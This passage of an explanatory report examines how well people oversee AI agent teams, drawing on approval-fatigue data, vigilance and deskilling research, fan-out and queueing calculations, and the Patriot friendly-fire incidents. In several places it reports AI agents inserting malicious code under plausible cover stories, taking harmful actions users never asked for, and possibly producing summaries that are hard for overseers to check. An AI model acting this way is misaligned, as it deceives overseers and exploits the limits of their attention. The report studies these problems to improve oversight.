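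The result is large, but it covers only the top row of the table of 1,000 recommendations. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. The payroll company Gusto, a customer, had at least one block in about 10 percent of its sessions, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the blocks were mistakes.

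The testers also had less at stake than a developer working on their own project. But participants also approved too much in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where supervising the agent was their whole task. They oversaw a simulated day of its work by deciding on each action themselves, by having an AI model review each one, or by writing standing rules beforehand. In their summary of the results, Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond the task than either alternative did, and that a person had explicitly approved most of those actions as they came up. How much people catch may still depend on what a prompt shows them and how much they have to lose.

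A high approval rate alone does not show whether people read what they approve. In real use, Anthropic's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many click through without reading. But a perfect officer in the county's example would approve 98 percent of recommendations, because 98 percent are good. A more telling figure is that 25 percent of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The only check those users could have is an automatic one.

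The company also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in the work.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells the agent, built the classifier, and promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours. In October it announced that the mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. But the experiment's design is sensible, and the decline over a session fits what developers say about themselves. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, a task closer to the duty officer's than answering a prompt about a file.

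### Do people and AI decide better together?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. In principle, a person who approves or rejects an AI system's advice should do better than either alone, since each can catch the other's mistakes. Later papers sometimes blur the finding, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite it as if the combination did worse than both.

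The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to decide something, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining a person with AI improved the result when the person was the better of the two, and made it worse when the AI was better. The table of 1,000 recommendations suggests why adding a person can make the result worse. When the software is right 98 percent of the time, most of the advice a person overrules will be correct, even if that person is fairly good at spotting errors.

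The pooled experiments ended in 2023, before agent teams were common, and many involved simple judgements with a known right answer. An average score also gives little weight to the rare disasters that approvers are there to prevent. The analysis is a good reason not to assume that a human check improves decisions, but a weaker reason to remove that check where a single error could kill people.

Military trials offer little evidence on how well people judge machine advice. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant made up of three agents, which advised people guarding a sensitive site in a simulation. One agent wrote an overall plan, another turned it into next steps, and the third answered questions. Participants could ignore all of the advice. When 14 threats came up, participants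 investigated 67 percent of them with the assistant and 84 percent without it, but resolved about the same share either way. Eye-tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant. Most of its suggestions seemed credible to the researchers, so participants probably investigated fewer threats because the assistant took up their attention.

The ten participants were employees of the simulation company CAE, and none had military experience. Trained staff officers might have used the advice better, or known when to ignore it. The Nellis comparison involved experienced planners, but it scored their plans against the software's and did not test how well they could judge the software's plans. The War College game comes closer to testing that, but it is only one game.

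### What approval does besides catching errors

People who defend approval reply that its purpose is to make someone answerable as well as to catch errors. One developer Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed reads and approves every line his agent writes, because colleagues will make decisions in meetings that rely on him knowing how the code works. His responsibility changes what he does before anything goes wrong. Wilcox and Metcalf argue similarly that good staff officers "own" a problem, because their recommendations affect the commander and the soldiers.

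Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the person can recognise bad advice. If an officer has approved fifty routine orders and has a one-in-twenty chance of noticing the bad one, her signature identifies someone to blame but does little to make the order safer. Approval works best when people review only a few important decisions and have enough time to understand each one.

Approvers also know things that aren't in any database. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents may get a lower price, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. Others wanted weekend prices, or thought five of the six tuna recipes in another task were enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect human review to remain necessary even as models improve, because people often change their idea of a correct answer once they see the results. The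 duty officer might know that the school's boiler broke down on Monday, but she doesn't need to be the final approver to contribute that. If she told the agents at 02:10, they could look for another shelter, whereas at 02:55 she could only reject the plan.

The third defence is deterrence. A human planner who expects a sceptical commander checks the figures before the briefing. The prospect of rejection doesn't affect a language model in this way, but the people who choose, configure and sell the agents respond to rejections if someone counts them. If a county's officers approved everything, its supplier would have no reason to fix the planner. This argument is based on how human organisations behave, and none of the studies above tested it. Approval records can also mislead. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference, so software that learns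 from past approvals could ask for approval less often on the actions that people had stopped reading.

### Approving the plan instead of each step

Many designers would rather ask people to approve one plan than fifty steps, because a plan shows what the steps are for and the reviewer reads it once. People who approve steps one at a time can also miss harm that several steps cause together. For example, an agent might ask to copy the list of evacuated addresses into a shared folder, and later ask to make that folder public so that volunteer drivers can open it. Both requests sound helpful, but approving them would publish a list of 300 empty houses. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem with a screen that links each request to earlier ones and to their combined effect.

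Anthropic's figures seem to support plan review. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it presents and only 3 percent of single requests. But these are rejection rates, and nobody has established how many of the rejected plans were wrong. People often send back a plan because they want something different. A plan also contains more to object to. If a user objected to any given step 3 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of objecting to at least one step in a plan of 16 would be

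1 − 0.97^16 = 0.39

The whole gap could therefore appear even if people read plans no more carefully than single requests. That probably isn't the full explanation, since a plan is easier to understand than a raw command. A real test would plant errors in both and compare how many errors people catch in each.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs by agent teams to the first error that led to the failure. The median error came 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error was in the record before the failure, and usually no agent acted on it. An AI model did the tracing, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a person who looked early and had access to the evidence could prevent a good deal of wasted or harmful work.

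Plan approval can catch only some errors. Of the 95 errors, 37 arose while the team was setting the scope or choosing what to do, 34 while it was carrying out steps, and 24 later, for instance when agents misread a result or checked it badly. Even a perfect reviewer of plans would have missed the 58 errors that arose after planning.

Approving a plan can also make people feel that they have already checked the work. In the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, most developers rarely watched an agent work after agreeing on a plan with it, so they could easily have missed a change like the buses' detour along the farm track.

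The duty officer could instead approve the plan once and have the software ask her again only when a step departs from it or cannot be undone. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues had similar preferences. Sixty-five percent wanted an agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to check in when its instructions were ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues add that people should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. An officer who rejects a farm track may mean only that track, or that no bus should leave the paved roads. If the software records only the narrower refusal, the agents may propose another farm track a minute later.

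## How well people supervise agents and step in

After the duty officer approves an evacuation plan, the agents carry it out while she watches. She is on the loop for each change they make, meaning she can step in but they don't wait for her approval. Without approval requests to prompt her, she has to work out for herself when to look.

### Four steps against the clock

To stop a bad change, a supervisor has to notice that something has happened, understand what it means, decide what to do, and act. She succeeds only if

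time to notice + understand + decide + act ≤ intervention window

When the lorry blocks the bridge at 03:40, the planning agent sends four buses down a farm track that is too narrow for them to turn round. If the new route appears on the officer's screen immediately and the first bus will reach the track at 03:48, the officer has eight minutes to step in.

| Step | What the officer does | Minutes |
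|---|---|---|
| Notice | Looks up from another district's messages and sees the new route | 3 |
| Understand | Checks the map and finds that the track floods before the bridge road | 3 |
| Decide | Chooses to hold the buses at the nearest high ground | 1 |
| Act | Radios four drivers | 2 |

The supervisor needs nine minutes to step in, and by then the first bus is on the track, even though she makes no mistakes. An alarm that let her notice the problem within 30 seconds would cut the total to six and a half minutes. A button that held all four buses at once would help even more, because she could press it first and check the map afterward.

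Richard and colleagues expect supervisors to have less time to step in when agents work in teams, because agents that delegate to one another do more in less time and a failure takes effect sooner. They also expect supervisors to need longer to understand what has happened. They measured neither effect, because their review covered ways of testing software, and testing supervision requires experiments with people.

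Supervisors can also fail at a step no matter how much time they have to intervene. They may stop looking, misunderstand what they see, or no longer know enough to judge it.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who was responsible for air defence at the US Army's Fort Bliss, asked researchers how to make operators vigilant at the right time. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on the Army's Patriot missile system in the late 1970s, tells this story in *Patriot Wars* (2017), an account of the system.

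Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for a rare event. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and reported each time it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that, although the jumps were no harder to see.

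Too many requests cause approval fatigue, and people also become less vigilant when too little happens. The officer could suffer from both in one night, clicking through forty street orders at 02:30 and then staring at a quiet map until 03:40. Better agents would reduce the fatigue by making fewer requests, but they would also leave her with longer stretches with nothing to do. In a 2013 study of people supervising several simulated unmanned vehicles, Mary Cummings and colleagues found that quiet periods led to boredom and distraction.

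Mackworth's clock was much duller than a map with moving buses, and a real supervisor knows that lives depend on her. The decline he measured may therefore not be the same size in people supervising agent teams. But nobody has found a way to make people watch an uneventful screen indefinitely, so relying on one person to do so all night is a poor plan.

### Losing track of the situation

A supervisor who is paying attention may still lack situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, set out these three parts in 1995. At 03:43 the duty officer's map shows only that four buses have changed route. To understand the change, she has to know that the farm track lies lower than the road. To predict what will happen next, she has to combine that with the river forecast.

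Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects people's awareness of a situation. They gave people a navigation task with an expert system, an older kind of program that reasons from written rules, and varied how much of the deciding the program did. When the program failed, participants had to continue without it. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well than those who had kept part of the decision. Endsley and Kiris attributed the poorer understanding mainly to participants reading the program's conclusions instead of working them out themselves.

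They called this the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". The term refers to a person's understanding of the situation, not their authority, so an officer with a working stop button can still have the problem.

The participants had one program to follow, and its output was short. Coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5.3, according to figures cited in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026). A minute of one agent's output therefore takes six to nine minutes to read, so a supervisor has to rely on summaries.

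Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted malicious code, and 94 percent failed to detect it. Even when a monitoring program displayed warnings, 56 percent accepted the code, and some said they had paid little attention to the alerts. A warning helps developers notice a problem sooner, but they still have to read the code to understand what is wrong with it. In 22 percent of the failures, the agent had a plausible cover story, which makes the problem harder to understand than an honest mistake.

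### Skills that fade with disuse

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who run industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine, take over when it fails, and do whatever else could not be automated. But operators who rarely run the plant by hand forget how, and the machine usually fails in unusual conditions, when they need the most skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training its operators.

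The same could happen to the county's officers. If agents draft every evacuation plan for three years while the officers who used to write them retire, the replacements will have read only finished plans. A replacement might not know that farm tracks flood first, and her ordinary work would not teach her that.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is already happening to people who supervise AI agents. Their slogan is that "oversight degrades the overseer", and the argument runs as follows:

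1. To supervise an agent, a person needs attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task.
2. People maintain these abilities by using them, and an agent takes over the work that would exercise them.
3. The supervisor gets worse at spotting errors and approves more of what the agent proposes.
4. Developers use approvals to train and evaluate agents, so the agents come to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that make the supervisor's job harder still.

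Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people now supervise agents badly or unhappily. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took shortcuts and felt distant from the agent-written code they had to review. A small workshop study by Carlos Rafael Catalan and colleagues found that software engineers skim or ignore their agents' long records of work. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post from people who found supervising agents mind-numbing. This evidence doesn't show that the same people used to supervise agents better.

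The evidence for lost skill comes from other uses of AI. The best is a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced a tool that highlights suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the tool was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain some of the drop, and the doctors were using an image detector, not supervising an agent. A second study found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task even less like supervising agents.

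The last step in the argument is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". They rightly point out that a developer could cause it unintentionally by counting approvals as successes. But they give no example of an agent that became harder to check in this way.

The strongest critics of Mitchell and colleagues would say that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts as it goes, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. It is reasonable to think that agents are harder to adapt to, but that doesn't settle whether people will adapt. To find out, researchers would have to test supervisors on flawed plans before and after six months of working with agents, and compare them with colleagues who kept drafting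 plans by hand.

Tired supervisors and deskilled supervisors also need different remedies. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as a single session went on, and a night's sleep might have restored their attention. But a new officer who doesn't know which roads flood won't learn that by resting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats both problems as degraded oversight, though its case is much better supported for attention than for skill.

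### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, worked out a simple estimate in the early 2000s. They called it fan-out:

fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long an agent can work before it needs a person, and attention time is how long the person then spends on it. If an agent runs for 15 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of an officer's time, she can attend to 15 / 5 = 3 others while it runs, so she can supervise 4 in total. Each gets 5 minutes in every 20, and she is busy for all 20.

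The formula is useful as a ceiling, but an organisation that staffed to it would overload its supervisors for several reasons.

If two agents need her at 03:40, one has to wait, and a bus may reach the farm track in the meantime. She also needs time to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes two and a half minutes, the attention time becomes seven and a half and the fan-out drops to 15 / 7.5 + 1 = 3. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) added such delays to the formula for drone operators, and their estimates of how many drones one person could control fell by up to 67 percent. Most of the delay came from lost situation awareness. Even with highly automated drones, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, that loss alone cut the estimate by 36 percent.

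Unattended time also shrinks when conditions get worse. The river agent might need the officer every 15 minutes on a calm night, but every 5 minutes during a flood, with gauges failing and roads closing. The fan-out would then be 5 / 5 + 1 = 2, so an officer assigned four agents on the basis of calm nights would have twice as many as she could manage.

The formula's most serious omission is the quality of the officer's attention. If she gave each agent one minute instead of five, the formula would give 15 / 1 + 1 = 16 agents. Anyone who treated fan-out as a target would count this as a fourfold improvement, even though she might be catching almost none of the agents' mistakes.

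Unattended time is hard to measure for agents built on language models. Robotics researchers defined it as the time before a neglected robot's performance fell below an acceptable level. Measuring the time until a software agent asks for help can overstate how long it can be left alone, because an agent that is confidently wrong doesn't ask. The planning agent sent buses down the farm track without asking a question, so this measure would wrongly suggest that it needed no attention.

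### ParallelPilot

Software developers already supervise several agents at once. Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, interviewed 14 developers who do this regularly. Eight of the developers usually ran three sessions at a time, and the most anyone had run on their own machine was eight. Fan-out would suggest similar numbers for agents that need a few minutes of attention every 15 minutes, but nobody measured those times.

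The team then built ParallelPilot, which adds three things to a developer's usual tools. A planning screen shows which tasks depend on one another, a logger records what each agent does, and a dashboard shows which agents have finished, hit an error, asked a question or got stuck. In August 2026, 16 developers used it for one small project and ordinary GitHub Copilot for another. Each project had six tickets (small, separate jobs) and a 20-minute limit.

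| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| "My interventions redirected the agent" (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Throughput rose by 63 percent, and developers ran about one more agent at peak. Noticing improved greatly, but the changes in feeling in control and in redirecting agents were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.414 for control). With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest real improvement in either, but it would probably have detected one as large as the improvement in noticing.

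So the dashboard helped with the first of the four steps and did little for the others. A stalled agent is easy to flag, but a developer has to know the code to redirect an agent that is doing the wrong thing. Some participants felt they knew the code less well when they used ParallelPilot. Two said that switching between sessions by hand had made them rebuild their understanding of each one, and another said, "I'm getting dumber". These remarks came after 20 minutes of use, so they describe disengagement and can't be evidence of lost skill. They do fit Endsley and Kiris's explanation that people understand less of what they no longer work out for themselves.

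The 63 percent increase in tickets doesn't show how many were done correctly. The researchers checked that the tickets corresponded to real code changes, but nobody had to review the code, and the study didn't measure how well participants verified it. When asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary tools.

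### One commander and a hundred robots

Some projects report far higher numbers. From 2017 to 2021, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran its OFFSET programme, in which teams tested swarms of small ground robots and drones in mock towns. Under the fan-out formula, a person supervising 100 robots that each needed five minutes of attention would have to leave each one alone for 99 × 5 = 495 minutes. That is more than eight hours, longer than anyone expects a small robot to work alone in a street battle.

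Yet one of the teams had a single commander run a mixed swarm of about 100 robots at the final exercise. Julie Adams and colleagues (2023) estimated the commander's workload during the missions in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The estimates frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions, and the researchers concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

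The commander could direct the swarm without supervising each robot. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which the user draws on a touchscreen to show where the swarm should concentrate, and the robots work out which robot goes where. The user then watches plots of how closely the swarm matches the drawing. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), which covers an earlier field test, explains that an operator who commands the whole swarm this way need not keep track of each robot. The researchers planned to measure how much mental effort this saved but had not yet done so.

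A count of robots per commander leaves out the other people who help run the swarm. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the human work among five roles. A swarm commander set the objectives and changed the plan, but didn't directly command the robots. An operator reported intelligence and recommended tactics, a health engineer dealt with the state of the swarm, and a field operations officer and support staff worked on the ground.

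Drawing on the touchscreen corresponds to giving an agent team's orchestrator a goal and watching overall progress. The duty officer could supervise a hundred subagents this way if she only wanted to know whether Eastbank was emptying on schedule, but she would be much less likely to learn that one of them had counted occupied beds. When a swarm searches a town, neighbouring robots can fill the small gap left by a lost one, but a single wrong fact can spoil the whole plan that an agent team writes. The number of robots a person can command is therefore a bad guide to the number of advisory agents she can check.

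### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The clearest documented failure of this kind of supervision involved the US Army's Patriot system, which launches missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army had first used automatic mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to manage every step of an interception.

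On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then looked for a way to keep the automatic mode but have a person take a second look. They ordered batteries to leave their launchers on standby, so that the system could track a target but not fire at it until somebody made a launcher ready. The next failure happened under this precaution, as Hawley describes it:

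1. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a possible shot.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher that became ready fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the place where the missile should have been, and it found a US Navy F-18.

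The pilot died. The director had noticed the alarm but didn't understand that the track was false, and he either didn't know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. The standby rule had in effect put him in the loop, since nothing could fire without his order, but he didn't know that the order amounted to approval. An Army board later decided that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered the board's judgment hindsight bias, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

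A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), found several causes of the Patriot missile system's friendly-fire shootdowns in the 2003 Iraq war. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in exercises. Data links were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot batteries engaged enemy missiles nine times, while allied aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

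When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy targets, even a rare mistake can account for a large share of the shots. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on about one flight in 20,500, but two of its eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were mistakes. An operator who saw a target should therefore have been far more suspicious than the software's general reliability suggested. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the allies controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft in it had to be theirs.

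The automation also did what the Army bought it to do. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths, so the Defense Science Board judged its missile defence a substantial success. The board still recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

Hawley blames the Army's preparation more than the individuals. After 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less, although he had warned in a 1992 paper about using automatic mode this way. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules require. He is judging his own prediction, so he is not neutral, but the Board's criticism of how operators learned to trust the software supports him.

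The director was mistaken about the state of the system he was supervising, and an agent team has many more states than Patriot's two modes and standby setting. The duty officer would have to know which agents can send messages to drivers, which are waiting for her, and which of her replies they will treat as permission. A language model may cope better with ambiguity than Patriot's fixed-rule software, which Hawley calls "brittle" in ambiguous situations, but that would not tell the duty officer what state the agents are in.

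The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added checks before firing, though Hawley thought the training was still too short. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units during the war, had acted sooner. After the F-18 shootdown, it forbade them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, although no more came, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight.

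## How much oversight remains as tempo rises

At 02:16 the duty officer had 44 minutes to judge one recommendation. If the agents keep sending recommendations, she has to spend less time on each, let some wait or leave some unopened, and all three let more errors through.

A short calculation gives an idea of how many. Retained oversight, the share of all errors that a person examines, notices and stops in time, is the product of three numbers:

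retained oversight = review coverage × detection rate × chance of acting in time

The chance of acting in time is the probability that she stops an error she has noticed before its intervention window closes.

### One officer and sixty recommendations

Suppose the officer needs five minutes on average to examine a recommendation, so she can check 12 an hour. She notices half of the errors in what she examines and stops 80 percent of those in time. These figures are illustrative.

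At six recommendations an hour she examines all of them, so she stops 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent of the errors. At 60 an hour she examines 12 and stops only 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8 percent. If errors are equally common at both rates, about 15 times as many get through each hour at the higher rate, because the agents make ten times as many and she stops a smaller share.

The multiplication is valid only if errors are as common in the recommendations she opens as in those she skips. An officer who could guess which ones were risky would do better. The calculation also assumes she is as alert at 05:00 as at midnight, which overestimates her alertness at 05:00.

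The 8 percent applies to an officer on the loop, where recommendations she doesn't open take effect anyway. If every order needed her approval, the 48 she had no time for would wait. This would prevent harm from the bad orders but also lose the benefit of the good ones, and few counties would hold back four-fifths of their orders during a flood. They would probably let her approve orders in batches instead, and any order she approved without reading would still count as unexamined.

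*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, states the same limit as an inequality. The number of outputs multiplied by the time each needs for a proper review must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Sixty recommendations at five minutes each need 300 minutes, and the officer has 60. If an organisation keeps exceeding the limit, the paper classes its oversight as nominal. That label is a little harsh on an officer who still stops 8 percent of errors, but the county could not honestly claim that she checks its orders. Training, better tools and extra staff raise the limit. Five officers would only just keep up with 60 recommendations an hour, and the county would need a sixth to stop a queue from building up.

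*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can oversee them. To avoid it, many organisations limit how long agents run without human intervention. Wang and colleagues cite figures on 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. These limits keep people involved, but each stop gives someone another item to review.

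### The queue before the overload

On paper the officer can cope with anything up to 12 recommendations an hour. In practice she falls behind sooner, because recommendations arrive in bunches and some take much longer than others to check. If both the gaps between arrivals and the review times vary at random (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), the average time from a recommendation's arrival to the end of her review is

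average time to clear = 1 / (R − A)

where R is the number she can review in an hour and A is the number that arrive. At six an hour this is 1/(12 − 6) of an hour, or 10 minutes. At nine an hour it is 20 minutes, and at eleven it is 60.

The same theory gives the probability that she clears a recommendation within a window of t hours:

1 − e^(−(R − A) × t)

At a tempo of six recommendations an hour and with a 16-minute window, she clears 80 percent of them in time, as in the example above. The table changes only the tempo and keeps the 16-minute window and the 50 percent detection rate.

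| Recommendations per hour | Average time to clear | Review coverage | Cleared in time | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 100% | 55% | 28% |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 100% | 23% | 12% |
| 60 | The queue never stops growing | 20% | 80%, if she opens only the newest | 8% |

At 11 recommendations an hour, the officer would be logged as having examined every one, but she would stop only 12 percent of the errors, hardly more than at 60 an hour. A county that monitored only coverage would therefore miss most of the damage.

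The last row depends on her ignoring the older messages. If she instead worked through her inbox in order, with one message arriving each minute, she would clear the first within five minutes of its arrival and the second within nine. The fourth would take 17 minutes, which is already too late, and every message after that would take longer still. Working in order would therefore reduce her oversight to almost nothing, though it is a sensible habit on a quiet night.

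The exact waiting times are less reliable than the pattern. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average time to clear a message at 11 an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60. A queue at that rate also takes days to reach its average length, so waits during a single night's flood would be shorter. Either way, an officer who is busy for 55 minutes of every hour has only five minutes an hour to catch up when three messages arrive together.

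### Reviewing faster, or with more help

The officer could instead spend one minute on each of the 60 recommendations, though with random arrivals she would need to average about 50 seconds to keep the queue short. The share of errors she stops then depends on how many she notices in a minute. If detection falls in proportion to time, from 50 to 10 percent, she stops 1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percent of the errors, the same as when she checked a fifth of the recommendations properly. If she notices 20 percent, she stops 16 percent, and if she notices 5 percent, she stops 4 percent.

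Reviewers can spot some errors at a glance, such as an order that names the wrong street, but a one-minute review catches none of the errors that can be found only by opening a source or making a phone call. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring how much time AI saves, reports an experiment in which all 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing a wrong figure corrected the figure. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews that never looked at such a line. For errors like these, the officer would do better to check 12 recommendations against their sources than to skim 60.

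More help for the reviewer is not free either. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked facts received various kinds of assistance, including search results, pieces of evidence and the model's confidence, and every kind made them take longer over each task. Suppose that such help raised the officer's detection rate from 50 to 70 percent but lengthened each review from five minutes to seven and a half, so that she could check only eight an hour. With six arriving an hour, the average time to clear would rise from 10 minutes to 30. Whether she gained would depend on the intervention window:

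| Intervention window | Errors stopped without help | Errors stopped with help |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 40% | 29% |
| 44 minutes | 49% | 54% |

A tool that improves review in an unhurried test can therefore make it worse on a busy night.

Sending the officer more cases can also make outcomes worse if it tires her. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imagined guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. One refers five actions a day to a person and the other refers 500, and the second ends up with the worse outcome. In the paper's model, the reviewer becomes less reliable as referrals increase, so the safest policy refers only some of the actions. These results come from a model applied to real scored data, not from a study of people. They fit the testers' decline over a session in Anthropic's experiment, but the best number of referrals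 for a real reviewer is unknown.

### What time pressure does to judgement

Experiments on people using AI advice suggest that time pressure damages judgement somewhat, even without a queue. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with an AI system's advice. Their reliance on the advice, scored from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI) to 1 (complete agreement), averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Their confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5, so they did not seem to notice any difference.

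*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, found no significant change in how often automation bias occurred under time pressure, but its effects seemed to be worse when it did. The AI's help also reduced the drop in performance that time pressure caused. An average score can therefore show that the advice helps hurried people overall while hiding the greater harm when it is wrong, which is when an overseer is needed.

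*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that time pressure slightly lowered accuracy and made people worse at telling when to follow the AI. Participants who stood to lose money spent 40 percent longer on their first decision and 10 percent longer considering the advice, yet they used the advice less well. If the duty officer reacted similarly to the thought of 600 people behind a flooded bridge, she would review more slowly without catching more errors, and the queue would grow.

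The evidence is mixed. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on AI support in emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people who had more time were more likely to switch from their own answer to the AI's. Participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, and extra time may have given them a chance to be persuaded by it, rightly or wrongly.

Thinking before seeing the advice, as Wilcox and Metcalf recommend, takes time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), hurried participants who saw the advice first were faster than those who answered first, and about as accurate. The duty officer has time to write down her own estimate when she has 44 minutes. If she has one minute per recommendation and spends it on her own estimate, she has no time left to check the recommendation.

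None of these studies gives a detection rate for evacuation orders. The differences they found are modest, which suggests that the officer's oversight shrinks mainly because she runs out of time and only partly because haste worsens her judgment. An experiment with a real backlog might lead to a different conclusion.

### Reading speed

The five-minute review in the example already leaves out most of what the agents write. Coding agents write six to nine times as fast as adults read. Long and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic that its agent takes about 12 actions and writes 3,200 words for a single user task. Reading all of that takes more than 13 minutes at the average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute, so someone who read everything could oversee four tasks an hour and do nothing else. The gap is about as wide for finished code, which agents write at 140 to 200 lines a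 minute and people who concentrate read at 20 to 40.

A team widens the gap because its agents write at the same time. If the six flood agents each wrote at the slower of the measured speeds for their full six minutes, they would produce about 73,000 tokens, and the officer would need almost four hours to read them. Real agents write less because they spend part of the time waiting for searches and databases.

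She can read a hundred-word recommendation in less than half a minute, so a shorter note or a faster reader would save almost nothing. She spends most of her five minutes checking whether the note is true, by opening the gauge readings or ringing the school, and agents have not reduced the time the school takes to answer.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

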